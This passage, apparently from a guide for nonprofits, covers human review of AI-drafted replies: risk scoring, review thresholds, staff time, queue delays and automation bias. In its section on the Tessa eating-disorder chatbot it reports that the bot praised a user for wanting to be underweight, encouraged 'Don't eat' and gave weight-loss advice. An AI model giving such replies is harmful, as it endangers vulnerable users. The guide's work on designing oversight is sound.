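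Scripted answers can also do harm when the software misinterprets a user's message. Tessa, a chatbot that researchers designed to help prevent eating disorders, originally used scripts. Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022) report in *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* that when Tessa asked users to write about when they had felt best about their bodies, one wrote that it was when she was underweight and could see her bones. Tessa praised her for recognising a moment of confidence and offered to help her feel that way more often. Each sentence in that reply would have looked fine to someone approving the script. The researchers replaced most of the enthusiastic replies with neutral ones, and chose between others using software that detects whether a message is positive or negative.

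An answer bank therefore suits factual questions that many people ask in similar words. It works poorly for open questions about how someone feels, unless the replies are generic enough to follow almost any message.

### Where a risk score comes from

When no fixed rule sends a draft to a person, the system needs a score for how likely the draft is to be wrong. Builders usually base this score on the model's confidence, agreement between repeated answers, a check by a second model, or how closely the draft matches its sources.

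The easiest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model how sure it is. The builder can also use the probabilities the model assigned to each word it wrote, if the model's supplier provides them. A third method is to show the model its own answer and ask whether it is correct. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) describes all three.

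To measure agreement, the system puts the same question to the model several times. Another program groups the answers by meaning, so that "two weeks" and "14 days" count as the same. The builder then calculates the *semantic entropy*, which measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here *p* is the share of answers in each group. If ten answers all give the same deadline, H is 0. If eight give one deadline and two give another, H is about 0.72, and if they split evenly between two deadlines, H is 1. A higher H means more disagreement, so the draft is riskier.

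Agreement only shows that the model is consistent. If the guidance it draws on is out of date, all ten answers may give the same wrong deadline. The model may also give different answers that are all correct, for instance when someone asks for a food bank and there are three nearby.

A second model can grade the draft against the question, though this requires another model call. The second model should preferably come from a different company, so that the two are less likely to make the same mistakes.

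With source matching, the software checks whether the documents support each statement in the draft. This is easier with a small, vetted library. Microsoft describes a bot for community health workers in India that consults around 40 documents from the Indian government, UNICEF and other health bodies. Source matching is better at finding invented rules than real rules that the model has applied to the wrong facts. The draft that counted the tenant's deadline from the date printed on her notice could cite the right guidance, and the model might give the same date every time. Eviction deadlines need a fixed rule because such a draft could get a low risk score on both measures.

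### How well scores find wrong answers

Researchers usually judge an uncertainty score by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one (*SENECA*, 2026). A score that always ranks wrong answers as more uncertain has an AUROC of 100%, and random scoring has 50%.

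*The Origins of Stochasticity* (June 2026) compared several scores on answers from Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of about 77% on one set of questions but 54% on another, barely better than the 50% expected by chance. Asking the model how sure it was did worse on both sets, at about 60% and 47%.

A charity needs to know how many of the wrong drafts would land in the half that reviewers read. Suppose that one draft in ten is wrong, and that the scores of right and wrong drafts follow bell curves of equal width. With an AUROC of 77%, the riskier half would contain about 83% of the wrong drafts. With an AUROC of 60% it would contain about 63%, and with an AUROC of 54% about 55%. A half picked at random would contain 50% on average.

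These results may not carry over to an advice service. A nonprofit would probably use a larger model, and the drafts it needs are longer than the short answers in the test. Llama also seems to have got nearly every question in the second set wrong, which left few right answers to compare with the wrong ones. But the drop from 77% to 54% is a good reason not to accept a builder's figure measured on questions other than the nonprofit's own.

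The same comparison tested whether the scores were *calibrated*, meaning that about 90 of every 100 answers with 90% confidence are correct. On the first set of questions, confidence derived from semantic entropy was off by 45 percentage points on average, even though it ranked the answers fairly well. On the second set, the model's stated confidence had a smaller average error, 34 points, but ranked the answers no better than chance. So a nonprofit has to test ranking and calibration separately.

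### Calibrating the score on the nonprofit's own cases

To calibrate a score, the charity collects past enquiries that reflect its usual mix, and the builder runs them through the system. Experienced advisers mark each draft right or wrong without seeing its score. The builder then sorts the drafts into bands by score and calculates the share of wrong drafts in each. The charity can then read a score as an error rate for its own work, for example 3% in the lowest band and 25% in the highest, even if the original scale was badly off.

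The charity should do this separately for each main subject where it has enough cases. A score that works for questions about benefits may be useless for housing, and an average over both would hide the difference. The charity also needs to repeat this when the builder changes the model or the guidance documents, because the old bands were based on the system before the change.

### Setting the threshold

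The invented charity gets 400 enquiries a day, and 40 of the drafts are wrong. To keep the arithmetic simple, the system scores all 400 in this example, although in practice the fixed rules would already have sent some to a person. Reviewers read the riskier half, which holds 80% of the wrong drafts, and the system sends the rest by itself.

Reviewers then see 32 wrong drafts. With a catch rate of 70% they stop about 22 and let about 10 through. The other 8 wrong drafts are in the half that nobody reads. In total, about 18 wrong answers a day go out, compared with 40 if nobody checks anything and 12 if reviewers manage to read all 400. In general:

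wrong answers sent = wrong drafts × (1 − share routed to reviewers × catch rate)

In this case that is 40 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.7), or 17.6.

Moving the threshold changes how many drafts reviewers read and how many errors get past them. The table adds two other thresholds, on the assumption that the riskiest 100 drafts include 22 of the wrong ones and the riskiest 300 include 38.

| Drafts reviewed | Drafts sent automatically | Wrong drafts reviewers see | Wrong drafts they catch | Wrong answers sent |
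|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 100 | 300 | 22 | 15 | 25 |
| 200 | 200 | 32 | 22 | 18 |
| 300 | 100 | 38 | 27 | 13 |
| 400 | 0 | 40 | 28 | 12 |

Reviewers stop about 15 wrong answers in the first 100 reviews and one or two in the last 100. The value of those last reviews depends on what the wrong answers are about and how much longer everyone else has to wait. The calculation counts every error equally, so a charity might set a stricter threshold for drafts about payments than for those about local events.

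If the score is weaker and the riskier half holds only 60% of the wrong drafts, reviewers see 24 of them and catch about 17, so about 23 wrong answers go out. If reviewers checked 200 drafts chosen at random, 26 would go out. The workload is the same in each case, but the weaker score prevents only about three more errors a day than a random choice, while the better one prevents about eight more. To match the better score just by reading more carefully, reviewers using the weaker one would have to raise their catch rate from 70% to about 93%.

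Staff at a busy service will be tempted to move the threshold so that they check fewer cases. Vince Dorie, a data scientist at Code for America, said that when GetCalFresh had a large backlog, it was easy to "dial-back the precision" and let the bot handle more conversations. This was reasonable for a bot that sent templated replies to simple questions. For generated advice, it would mean less checking on the days when staff have the least time to notice problems. A charity can prevent this by agreeing in advance how far a shift supervisor may move the threshold, and by not letting her change the fixed rules.

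### Missed escalations

A missed escalation is a case that the system handled by itself but should have sent to a person. Nobody reviews it, so it doesn't appear in any count of reviewers' corrections. In the invented charity, 8 of the 18 wrong answers sent each day come from missed escalations, compared with 16 of 23 under the weaker score.

Reviewers correct about 22 drafts a day with the good score and about 17 with the weak one, because the weak score leaves more of the errors in drafts that no one checks. A manager who sees the drop in the charity's own records might conclude that the drafts had improved.

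Fixed rules miss cases too, because software has to detect which rule applies. Ask-a-Question flags urgent messages by looking for words that suggest a medical emergency, such as intense nausea during pregnancy, according to IDinsight's *Using AI to improve maternal health chatbots in South Africa*. A woman who writes that she "can't keep anything down" might use none of the listed words. Reach Digital Health puts the accuracy of urgency detection at 85%, but accuracy is the wrong measure for a rare event. If 2% of messages were urgent, software that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate. A nonprofit should ask its builder what share of urgent messages the software flags.

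Any list of crisis words would probably miss an exchange that one of Tessa's early users had with the chatbot. WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot* reports that the bot asked the person to set a small goal for healthy eating. The person answered "Don't eat", and the bot told them to give themselves a pat on the back.

The researchers found such failures by reading the conversations. Chan and colleagues read 52,129 user comments and the bot's replies in at most 60 hours over six months. At more than 2,500 lines an hour, they must have been skimming, and they had no written standard for what counted as a problem, but they still found recurring faults. In the 26,305 lines of user comments they read after making most of their changes, they found only a few minor errors.

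A service with more conversations than staff can skim should draw a random sample from the cases the system handled alone. It has to be random because complaints come only from people who noticed a problem, and a search for worrying words will miss the same messages as the original rule. If reviewers find that 4% of the sampled answers are wrong, the score works about as well as the invented charity hoped, while 8% would put it closer to the weaker version. Reviewers should also compare results for different groups of service users. In the WHYY article, Marzyeh Ghassemi, who studies machine learning in health at MIT, warns that models are sometimes wrong more often for groups such as women and minorities.

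### The Tessa chatbot

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American nonprofit, had run a helpline for more than 20 years. Nearly 70,000 people used it in its last full year. According to WHYY, the helpline had five or six paid staff, two supervisors and between 90 and 165 volunteers at a time. Demand more than doubled after the start of the pandemic, and more of the people contacting it were suicidal or suffering abuse. The helpline couldn't respond immediately to 46% of first contacts, and some messages waited 6 to 11 days.

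On March 31, 2023, NEDA told its helpline staff that they would lose their jobs, four days after they formally notified it that they had voted to unionize. NEDA denied that the union was the reason and cited demand, legal liability and volunteers' lack of crisis training. Managers told volunteers that NEDA would expand automated help through Tessa. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, later said that closing the helpline and promoting Tessa were separate decisions, and that NEDA had never meant to suggest that the bot could offer the same human connection.

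In a small trial, college students who used Tessa had fewer concerns about their weight and shape three and six months later than a control group. But the tested version used pre-written replies, and Cass, the company that ran the bot, changed it in 2022. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that a system upgrade added a question-and-answer feature that could generate new text. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, said NEDA's contract covered the change. Thompson said Cass never told NEDA about it and NEDA would not have approved it. Cheddar's *How chatbots are replacing humans on eating disorder help line* quotes NEDA as saying in a statement that the arrangement had left "zero opportunity for generative programming".

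One warning came in October 2022, when the head of another eating disorder charity sent NEDA screenshots in which Tessa told her to choose healthy snacks over unhealthy ones. Cass said the text came from a script, but one of Tessa's designers denied that her team had written it. Rauws said the generative feature produced another unsuitable answer early in 2023 and that Cass dealt with it straight away. Thompson said she didn't know which incident he meant.

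In late May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had herself had an eating disorder, tried the bot. It told her that she could lose one to two pounds a week, should eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and should aim for a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. She pointed out that this advice might sound harmless to most people, but that a focus on losing weight feeds an eating disorder. NEDA took Tessa down on May 30, less than a day after she sent it screenshots.

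The harm rating would have put Tessa's dieting advice in the strictest category, because the advice could make a dangerous illness worse and someone who already wants to lose weight is unlikely to recognise it as a mistake. A fixed rule should have prevented Tessa from sending any generated text about food, weight or exercise without a person's approval. A risk score would have been a poor substitute. The advice was wrong because of who was asking, but it is standard dieting advice, so a model could give it confidently and repeat it consistently, and a general health website would support it.

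The ratings therefore apply only to a particular version of the system. NEDA's partners had assessed a bot that could only choose from approved replies, and a rating for that bot is little evidence about one that can write its own. If a system changes from scripted to generated answers, the nonprofit should repeat the whole procedure before any service user sees the new version. Tessa's original scripts also had problems, and *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* disputes that the first version was truly rule-based, since it used an AI component to judge the tone of messages. Even so, the scripts' designers could read every reply in advance and rewrite the bad ones.

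### Whether a system should answer service users directly

Some people conclude from cases like Tessa that a person should take part in every emotional conversation. Kanter and Fine (2023), in *Is your nonprofit thinking about using ChatGPT?*, argue that a chatbot can't grasp the nuances of a caller's pain or offer the empathy she needs, and that nonprofits should never use AI mainly to cut staff. They prefer the Trevor Project's approach, which uses a chatbot to train helpline volunteers but never to talk to people seeking help. NEDA's volunteers made a similar case from experience. Many had recovered from eating disorders, and some of the people who wrote to them came back repeatedly because they had nobody else to talk to.

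But requiring a person doesn't ensure that one is available. Some people waited 11 days for a reply from NEDA's human service. Limited, scripted bots may help people while they wait. *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists*, a randomised trial among people awaiting eating disorder treatment, found small to moderate improvements in users' mental health. This supports offering a tightly scripted session to people already waiting for treatment, but not replacing the treatment or letting a bot improvise.

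The argument for letting a chatbot answer people directly is stronger when they mainly need information and few of them would otherwise get it. The Israeli nonprofit PollyLabs built a WhatsApp chatbot called Raboti for military reservists and their families, many of whom don't claim the benefits they are entitled to. It asks ten questions, works out what a family may qualify for, explains which documents are missing and keeps sending reminders. eJewishPhilanthropy's *Nonprofits are embracing AI. Are their funders ready?* reports that Raboti reached nearly 7,800 people in about eight months. The cost per user has fallen from about 50 cents to about 20. Some traditional donors asked how a bot could stand in for a case manager. But most of these families had not claimed the money, so without the bot they may have had no help at all.

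Raboti identified $31 million in benefits, but families had claimed only a little over $1.3 million, or about 4%. Some claims may still have been in progress. The amount claimed is the better measure of what the bot has achieved so far, and it is a lot of money for a service this cheap. Neither figure measures how many families Raboti wrongly told they were entitled to nothing.

Kanter and Fine are mainly worried about people in distress, while PollyLabs is trying to reach people who have given up on paperwork, so their positions conflict less than they seem to. They do conflict when a practical question becomes an emotional one, as when a reservist's wife asks about a grant and mentions that her husband hasn't slept for weeks. Faith Fischetti, a NEDA volunteer, suggested keeping both a helpline with human staff and a chatbot that is available around the clock and refers people to a crisis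 line. That would have cost NEDA more than the bot alone, but the bot could have referred people to the helpline.

A service like Raboti could also use the harm rating to decide where to assign a few hours of staff time. Staff could first read the conversations in which the bot found nothing, because those families have no reason to look further. If the bot wrongly tells a family that it may qualify, the agency that pays the benefit will probably catch the mistake when it assesses the claim. A case manager could also phone families who are still missing the same document after several reminders. Those calls would cost far more than 20 cents each, but they would go to families already known to be owed money.

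## What the check costs in staff time and waiting

Checking a draft takes staff time even when the draft is right, so a nonprofit can't count all the time it saves on writing as a gain. It has to subtract the time reviewers spend reading and correcting drafts, and the time someone spends writing a reply from scratch after a reviewer rejects one:

time saved per case = manual time − review time − (share edited × editing time) − (share rejected × manual time)

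Suppose the manual time, which is how long a member of staff needs to answer without the system, is 10 minutes, and a review takes 3. Suppose also that reviewers edit 15% of drafts, at 2 minutes each, and reject 5%, which staff then answer manually. Averaged over all cases, edits add 0.3 minutes and rejections add 0.5, so the system saves 10 − 3 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 6.2 minutes per case.

If the other figures stay the same, the saving disappears when a review takes 9.2 minutes. Reading a few paragraphs takes less time than that, but a reviewer might need 9.2 minutes if she reads the whole conversation, opens the guidance and works out the answer herself. Checking an eviction deadline thoroughly involves all three steps, so a draft may save the least time in the cases that most need checking.

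The formula subtracts only one person's reading time. If a supervisor approves the draft and the adviser then reads it too, the nonprofit should also subtract the adviser's reading time.

A high rejection rate can also cancel the time saved. If each review takes 3 minutes, this happens once reviewers reject about two-thirds of the drafts. LactApp, a company in Barcelona whose breastfeeding experts answer mothers by chat, had trouble getting its experts to use drafts. *Assisting Breastfeeding and Maternity Experts in Responding to User Queries* (Bouayad-Agha, Gomez Sebastià and colleagues, 2024) reports that experts began 8% of their messages from an AI draft in February 2024 and 21% in May. The rest were not all rejections, because experts could ignore a draft without reading it and some messages had none. But the system drafted a reply to every mother's message above a minimum length, even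 if it contained no question, and the company concluded that this was a burden. It then built a version, not yet in live use, that first checks for a question. The new version also summarises long messages, because experts spent much of their time searching them for the key facts.

### A debt charity's letters

The Money Advice Trust, the British charity behind National Debtline, sends people a letter after each call to confirm the advice. Software currently fills in a standard letter, but the trust has tested a system that writes a personal one from the call transcript and case records. Money Advice Trust's *MaPS Transformation Grant* (2026) describes two pilots with 20 advisers each. The advisers assessed 191 letters in the first pilot and 370 in the second. They said whether each letter repeated their advice correctly and rated it green (fit to send), amber (fit to send after an edit of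 less than two to three minutes) or red (unsuitable even after a quick edit).

Joseph (2026), the trust's director of strategy, reports in *Harnessing AI to transform Confirmation of Advice letters* that over 45% of the letters were ready to send and another 47% needed only these short edits. The detailed results differ slightly. In those, 48.1% of letters were green and 7.3% were red, leaving 44.6% amber.

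The trust doesn't report how long advisers took to read a letter. If reading took 3 minutes, editing took 3 and writing a letter by hand took 10, a reviewed letter would take about 5 more minutes of staff time than the automatic one. In return, the trust would get a more personal letter, which it says would otherwise have been prohibitively expensive. The system would save about 4.9 minutes per letter compared with writing by hand, but nobody writes these letters by hand now. A nonprofit using the formula should therefore enter the time its staff spend on each letter now, which may be zero.

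Nearly half the letters needed no changes, but advisers had to read them all to find out which. The trust could skip reading those letters only if it had a reliable way to identify them in advance. Joseph writes that outputs must always be reviewed, while the pilot report lists the level of human oversight as an open question.

The time an edit takes is also a poor guide to how serious the mistake was. A reviewer can correct a wrong date in a few seconds, but has to notice it first. In the second pilot, advisers said 18.9% of letters did not repeat their advice correctly, down from 27.2% in the first. Only 7.3% of letters were rated red, so at least one in ten misreported the advice and still got a green or amber rating.

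### Drafted replies to patients

Hospitals have more precise measurements, because their record systems log when a clinician opens a message, starts a reply and sends it. At UC San Diego Health, 52 physicians volunteered to try AI-drafted replies to patients. Researchers randomly chose 25 to start at once and 27 to start three weeks later, and compared both groups with 70 colleagues who didn't have the tool. Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) analysed 10,679 replies in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*. With drafts available, reading time rose by 21.8% and replies got 17.9% longer. Writing time fell by 5.9%, but that could have been chance.

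*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) shows how extra reading can cancel out the time saved by faster writing. The study examined 919 replies by 100 clinicians at a Dutch hospital in Groningen. The table compares replies that kept a meaningful part of the AI draft with replies that clinicians wrote from scratch.

| Median time | Kept part of the draft | Started from a blank page |
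|---|---|---|
| Before starting the reply | 53 seconds | 34 seconds |
| Writing | 74 seconds | 88 seconds |
| Total | 153 seconds | 157 seconds |

The difference in total time was not statistically significant. Clinicians chose when to use a draft and would have picked the ones that looked useful, so the comparison probably favours drafts. They started from the draft in 58% of replies but kept a meaningful part of it in only about a quarter. When they started from a draft but replaced nearly all of it, they took 171 seconds.

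Other hospitals also report limited use of AI drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies. Clinicians in one hospital system used 12% of drafts. In another, use rose from 17.5% to 35.8%, but clinicians sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing.

Some trials did save time, though some staff gained little. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* (Wang and Wang, 2026) describes a pilot in which drafts saved an average of 13 seconds per message, with support staff saving 23 seconds and clinicians only 3. A nonprofit whose advisers and supervisors both review drafts should time each group separately, because an average could hide that one group gains almost nothing.

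Staff often feel more benefit than the logs record. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* reports that clinicians in a five-week pilot felt less burdened and less exhausted, although they spent as much time reading and writing as before. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of health workers, found that those who used generative AI estimated it saved them 26 minutes of documentation a day, but their overall documentation burden was no different from that of non-users. Reducing exhaustion is worthwhile, especially for a charity that struggles to keep its volunteers, but it doesn't give staff time for more cases.

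These results may understate how much time an advice charity could save. The Groningen clinicians needed only about two and a half minutes to write a reply, so a draft could save them little time. An adviser who spends ten minutes searching guidance could save more, which may be why Signpost's staff got nearly 70% more done while still checking every draft. The two hospital trials also used models from 2023 and 2024. Better models should reduce editing and rejections, but reviewers would still have to read each draft. In both trials, the extra reading offset most or all of the time saved on writing.

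### When there are more drafts than reviewing hours

The system can save time on every case and still produce more drafts than the staff can review. The invented charity's 400 daily drafts take 3 minutes each to review, or 20 staff hours in total. Its three supervisors work five hours each, so in their 15 hours they finish 300 drafts, and 100 people have no answer when the office closes. Of the 300 drafts, 30 are wrong, and the supervisors catch 21 and send the other 9. If 400 more enquiries arrive the next day, the backlog grows by another 100, and it keeps growing until people give up or the charity changes something.

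If the supervisors spent only 2.25 minutes on each answer, they could check all 400, but they would miss more mistakes. If the catch rate fell from 70% to 50%, 20 wrong answers would go out. The 50% is an assumption, though hurried reviewers tend to rely more on the system. Compared with careful review, 100 more people would get an answer that day, and 11 more would get a wrong one. Hurrying is therefore better only if a wrong answer does less than about nine times as much harm as making someone wait until the next day.

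The table adds two alternatives. In one, the supervisors review only the riskier half of the drafts, as ranked by the better of the two risk scores from the earlier example. In the other, the charity finds enough supervisors to review every draft. All four rows assume that enquiries arrive evenly.

| What the charity does | Hours spent reviewing | Wrong answers sent | People unanswered at closing |
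|---|---|---|---|
| Three supervisors review in order, 3 minutes each | 15 | 9 | 100 |
| Three supervisors hurry, 2.25 minutes each | 15 | 20 | 0 |
| Three supervisors review the riskier half, 3 minutes each | 10 | 18 | 0 |
| More supervisors review everything, 3 minutes each | 20 | 12 | 0 |

Reading half the drafts properly takes a third less time than rushing through all of them, and slightly fewer wrong answers get sent. With the weaker score, reading half would send about 23 wrong answers, slightly more than rushing through them all.

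These figures leave out the time for corrections, and a charity that measures only reading time will overestimate how many cases its staff can finish. If the supervisors also edit and rewrite drafts at the rates in the first calculation, each case takes 3.8 minutes on average and they finish about 237 a day instead of 300.

### Why waits rise steeply near full capacity

Three supervisors can review 300 cases a day, but the charity shouldn't plan to send them that many. Enquiries arrive irregularly, and some reviews take much longer than others. A supervisor with nothing to do at ten o'clock can't save that time for a rush at eleven. With little spare capacity, the supervisors also take longer to clear the queue after each rush.

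A standard model of a queue with several servers gives the average wait before a review starts:

average wait in hours = *P* ÷ (*c* − *a*)

Here *a* is the number of cases that arrive per hour, *c* is the number the supervisors can review per hour, and *P* is the chance that all of them are busy when a new case arrives. Three supervisors who each take 3 minutes per case can review 60 cases an hour. If the charity sends 200 cases over the five-hour day, 40 arrive each hour and *P* is 0.44. The average wait is 0.44 ÷ 20 hours, or about 1.3 minutes. If it sends 280, 56 arrive each hour and *P* is 0.88, so the average wait is 0.88 ÷ 4 hours, or about 13 minutes. With 40% more cases, people wait about ten times as long, because the chance that all three supervisors are busy doubles and the spare capacity falls from 20 cases an hour to 4.

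| Cases reviewed per day | Share of capacity used | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 67% | 1.3 minutes |
| 240 | 80% | 3.2 minutes |
| 280 | 93% | 13 minutes |
| 290 | 97% | 28 minutes |
| 300 | 100% | Grows for as long as cases keep arriving |

The model assumes that cases arrive at random but at the same average rate all day, and that reviews average 3 minutes, with many short ones and a few long ones. It also assumes that supervisors share one queue, take cases in order, work at the same speed and never take breaks, and that nobody gives up waiting. The formula applies only once the queue has been running long enough to settle. At 280 cases a day, a five-hour shift that starts with an empty queue would end before the queue settles, so the real average wait would be lower than 13 minutes, though a morning rush would raise it. These waiting times are therefore rough estimates,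 but when arrivals are irregular, waits will rise sharply as the queue nears capacity.

Small changes in review time have a large effect on the wait for the same reason. If corrections raise the average review time to 3.8 minutes per case, the wait at 200 cases a day rises from 1.3 minutes to about 6.

In the model, a simple count of hours also underestimates the staff needed. Reviewing all 400 drafts takes 20 hours, which four supervisors could just supply, but they would have no spare capacity and the queue would keep growing. With five supervisors, the average wait would be under 2 minutes. Rushing each review to 2.25 minutes also uses every available minute, so with irregular arrivals some people would probably still be waiting at closing time.

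### How one company coped with too many reviews

A software company provides the most detailed record of AI increasing work faster than an organisation adds reviewers. Programmers submit each code change as a "pull request", which a colleague normally reviews before it goes into the product. In June 2025 the company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of completed requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, July 2026) tracked 802 developers and 196,212 requests between January 2024 and April 2026. Requests grew to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many requests.

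The share of requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that a reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%, while approvals without comment stayed at around half of all requests. Automated review rose from about 19% of requests to 84% and took up much of the extra work.

Requests that still got a review with comments also took longer. Before the increase, 90% of them were finished within about 63 hours of the programmer's first saved work. That figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The figure for all requests recovered only because more of them skipped this kind of review. A charity that tracks one average response time could similarly think its reviewers had caught up when they were just reviewing less. It should record the wait for reviewed cases separately, alongside the share of cases that people review.

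He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers had to reverse did not rise, for example, but this measure misses many defects. The study covers a single company with generous AI budgets, and the developers chose when to start using the tools. Programmers can often undo a bad change after release, while a tenant who has missed a court deadline may not get another chance. Letting cases skip review is therefore riskier in a charity's work.

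*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) draws on interviews with 24 developers who have heavy review loads, and describes fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews as a result of the extra volume. To manage review work, He and colleagues advise organisations to set targets for how many outputs people review and how thoroughly, and to decide in advance which ones may go through without a person. Otherwise, tired reviewers decide case by case what to let through unreviewed.

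### What waiting costs service users

People in a long queue may give up, and some lose money as a result. In Missouri, applicants for SNAP, the American food benefit, must complete an interview, many of them through a state call centre. *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) uses figures from a lawsuit over the centre's delays. Callers abandoned 32% of calls that reached the interview queue. Nearly half of all refused applications failed on procedural grounds, such as a missed interview, rather than ineligibility. A judge ruled that the state had violated applicants' right to due process.

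The delays in Missouri came from a shortage of interviewers, not from people checking AI drafts, but a review queue can also cause delays. Someone who hangs up but still needs food benefits has to call again, and some people in the lawsuit called ten to twenty times. Daw and colleagues point out that a common staffing formula treats everyone who hangs up as gone for good, so it underestimates the staff needed.

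Slow replies will also lead people to write again. Suppose the invented charity reviews 280 cases a day and 14 people send a second message to ask whether anyone has seen their first. If each repeat message joins the queue as a new case, the supervisors have 294 to review, and the average wait in the model rises from 13 minutes to 48. The builder can prevent much of this by attaching repeat messages to the original case and by immediately telling people that their message has arrived and when to expect an answer.

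Messages that arrive when the office is closed wait longest. *AI-augmented communication improves HIV PrEP initiation and persistence* reports on a chatbot with human review at clinics that prescribe medicine to prevent HIV. About 30% of its messages came outside clinic hours. If a charity reviewed every reply before sending it and 30% of its 200 daily cases came in overnight, 60 would be waiting when it opened. Three supervisors would need an hour to clear them, and anyone who wrote during that hour would also wait. An extra supervisor would therefore help more in the first hour than in the afternoon.

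### Weighing the wait against a wrong answer

In the invented charity, 10% of drafts are wrong, and careful review reduces that to 3%. For every 100 people whose replies are reviewed, 7 avoid a wrong answer and all 100 wait. If review takes until the next day, it is worthwhile only when a wrong answer does more than about 14 times as much harm as a day's delay. If only 1% of drafts on a subject are wrong, the threshold rises to about 140 times.

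Someone who writes in the evening to ask when the office opens tomorrow may waste a journey if the answer is wrong or doesn't come before they set out. The two harms are about equal, so the system should answer straight away.

For a tenant with ten days left to challenge an eviction, a day's delay means some worry and less time to prepare her papers. If the draft gives the wrong date, she could lose her home. That is far more than 14 times as bad as the delay, and bad enough to justify a review even if only 1% of drafts were wrong.

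If the tenant's deadline is this afternoon, she could lose her home by waiting until tomorrow, just as she could by getting a wrong answer. The charity would do better to review her case before the others than to send the draft unchecked. Suppose 28 of the 280 daily cases are urgent and go to the front of the queue. In the model, they wait about a minute on average, and everyone else waits about 14.5 minutes instead of 13. The system can also immediately send her a message, approved in advance by staff, that says her deadline may be close and explains how to phone the duty adviser.

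Moving urgent cases up the queue works only if the system recognises them. A tenant may not mention her deadline because she doesn't know she has one, and her case waits with the rest. The charity can protect her by keeping the whole queue short. If 80 of the 280 cases are routine questions that the system can answer by itself, removing them cuts the average wait for the other 200 from about 13 minutes to 1.3 minutes.

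## How reviewers come to defer to the system

The invented charity's supervisors are assumed to catch 70% of the wrong drafts they read, but real reviewers may do much worse. Reviewers can make two kinds of mistake. Automation bias means accepting a system's wrong output, or missing what it failed to flag, because the reviewer trusts the system instead of checking for herself. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring correct output. Either mistake can leave the service user with a wrong answer, and telling reviewers to be more suspicious may reduce automation bias but increase under-reliance.

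### An experiment with nonprofit caseworkers

The closest evidence for an advice charity is a randomised experiment. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested how a chatbot's suggestions changed the answers of 125 caseworkers from nonprofits in the Los Angeles area. These caseworkers help people apply for many programmes, so few are experts in any one. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about SNAP, the food benefit, on topics where state agencies often make mistakes. The researchers asked them not to use Google, chatbots or other outside help.

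Thirty-one caseworkers saw only the questions, and the other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each one. Language models had written the suggestions in advance and experts had marked them right or wrong, so the researchers could decide how many wrong suggestions each caseworker saw, from none to 21 out of 45. In the table, the average accuracy of the suggestions is calculated from the number of caseworkers at each accuracy level.

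| Suggestions | Caseworkers | Average accuracy of suggestions | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | – | 49% |
| Low quality (53–73% correct) | 26 | 63% | 57% |
| Medium quality (80–93% correct) | 17 | 87% | 73% |
| High quality (96–100% correct) | 51 | 98% | 76% |

Guessing would have produced a score of 20–25%, so the questions were hard but not hopeless. Even low-quality suggestions helped on average.

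The averages don't show how wrong suggestions affected accuracy. For 35 of the questions, the researchers had both a correct suggestion and a plausible wrong one. Caseworkers without suggestions got 38% of these questions right. Those who saw a correct suggestion got 73% right, while a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points. Accuracy fell most on the easiest questions, from about three-quarters among unaided caseworkers to roughly a quarter among those who saw a wrong suggestion. Only four questions counted as easy, so the exact size of this drop is uncertain, but many caseworkers clearly gave up an answer they would otherwise have got right.

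Across all 35 questions, a correct suggestion added about 35 points and a wrong one took away 18, so suggestions would help on balance unless more than about two-thirds were wrong. On the easy questions, a correct suggestion could add at most 25 points, because most people already knew the answer, and a wrong one took away about 50. Suggestions on these questions would do more harm than good if more than a third were wrong, and perhaps at a lower error rate.

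The caseworkers' estimates of their chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation (0.04) with its true accuracy. They reported following about 70% of suggestions, and they agreed with good and bad chatbots at rates that didn't differ significantly. The best predictor of whether a caseworker would accept the next suggestion was how often she had accepted earlier ones. Years of experience made little difference to accuracy.

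Suggestions also made little difference to how long caseworkers took. The median was 37 seconds per question with a suggestion and 38 without. Reading the suggestion must have taken some of that time, so caseworkers probably spent less of it working out the answer themselves.

The experiment gives an idea of how far the catch rate could fall, though it doesn't measure that rate directly, because a caseworker could reject a wrong suggestion and then choose another wrong answer. Suppose the invented charity's supervisors would answer 90% of enquiries correctly on their own, and a wrong draft reduced this by two-thirds, as wrong suggestions did on the experiment's easy questions. They would then catch 30% of the wrong drafts instead of 70%. If they reviewed everything, 28 of the day's 40 wrong drafts would reach service users instead of 12.

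A supervisor should do better than that, because she can open the guidance, ask a colleague or write back to the service user. The caseworkers could do none of these, and the suggestions they saw had no citations. The researchers also picked the most plausible wrong suggestions they had, and the caseworkers said only about half of the questions resembled their daily work. In other ways the experiment was easier than real life, because nobody had to type a question and the options were already laid out. Nava's chatbot, on which the researchers modelled the experiment, answered 85% of the multiple-choice questions correctly but only 76% when the same questions were open-ended.

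### When caseworkers ignored correct suggestions

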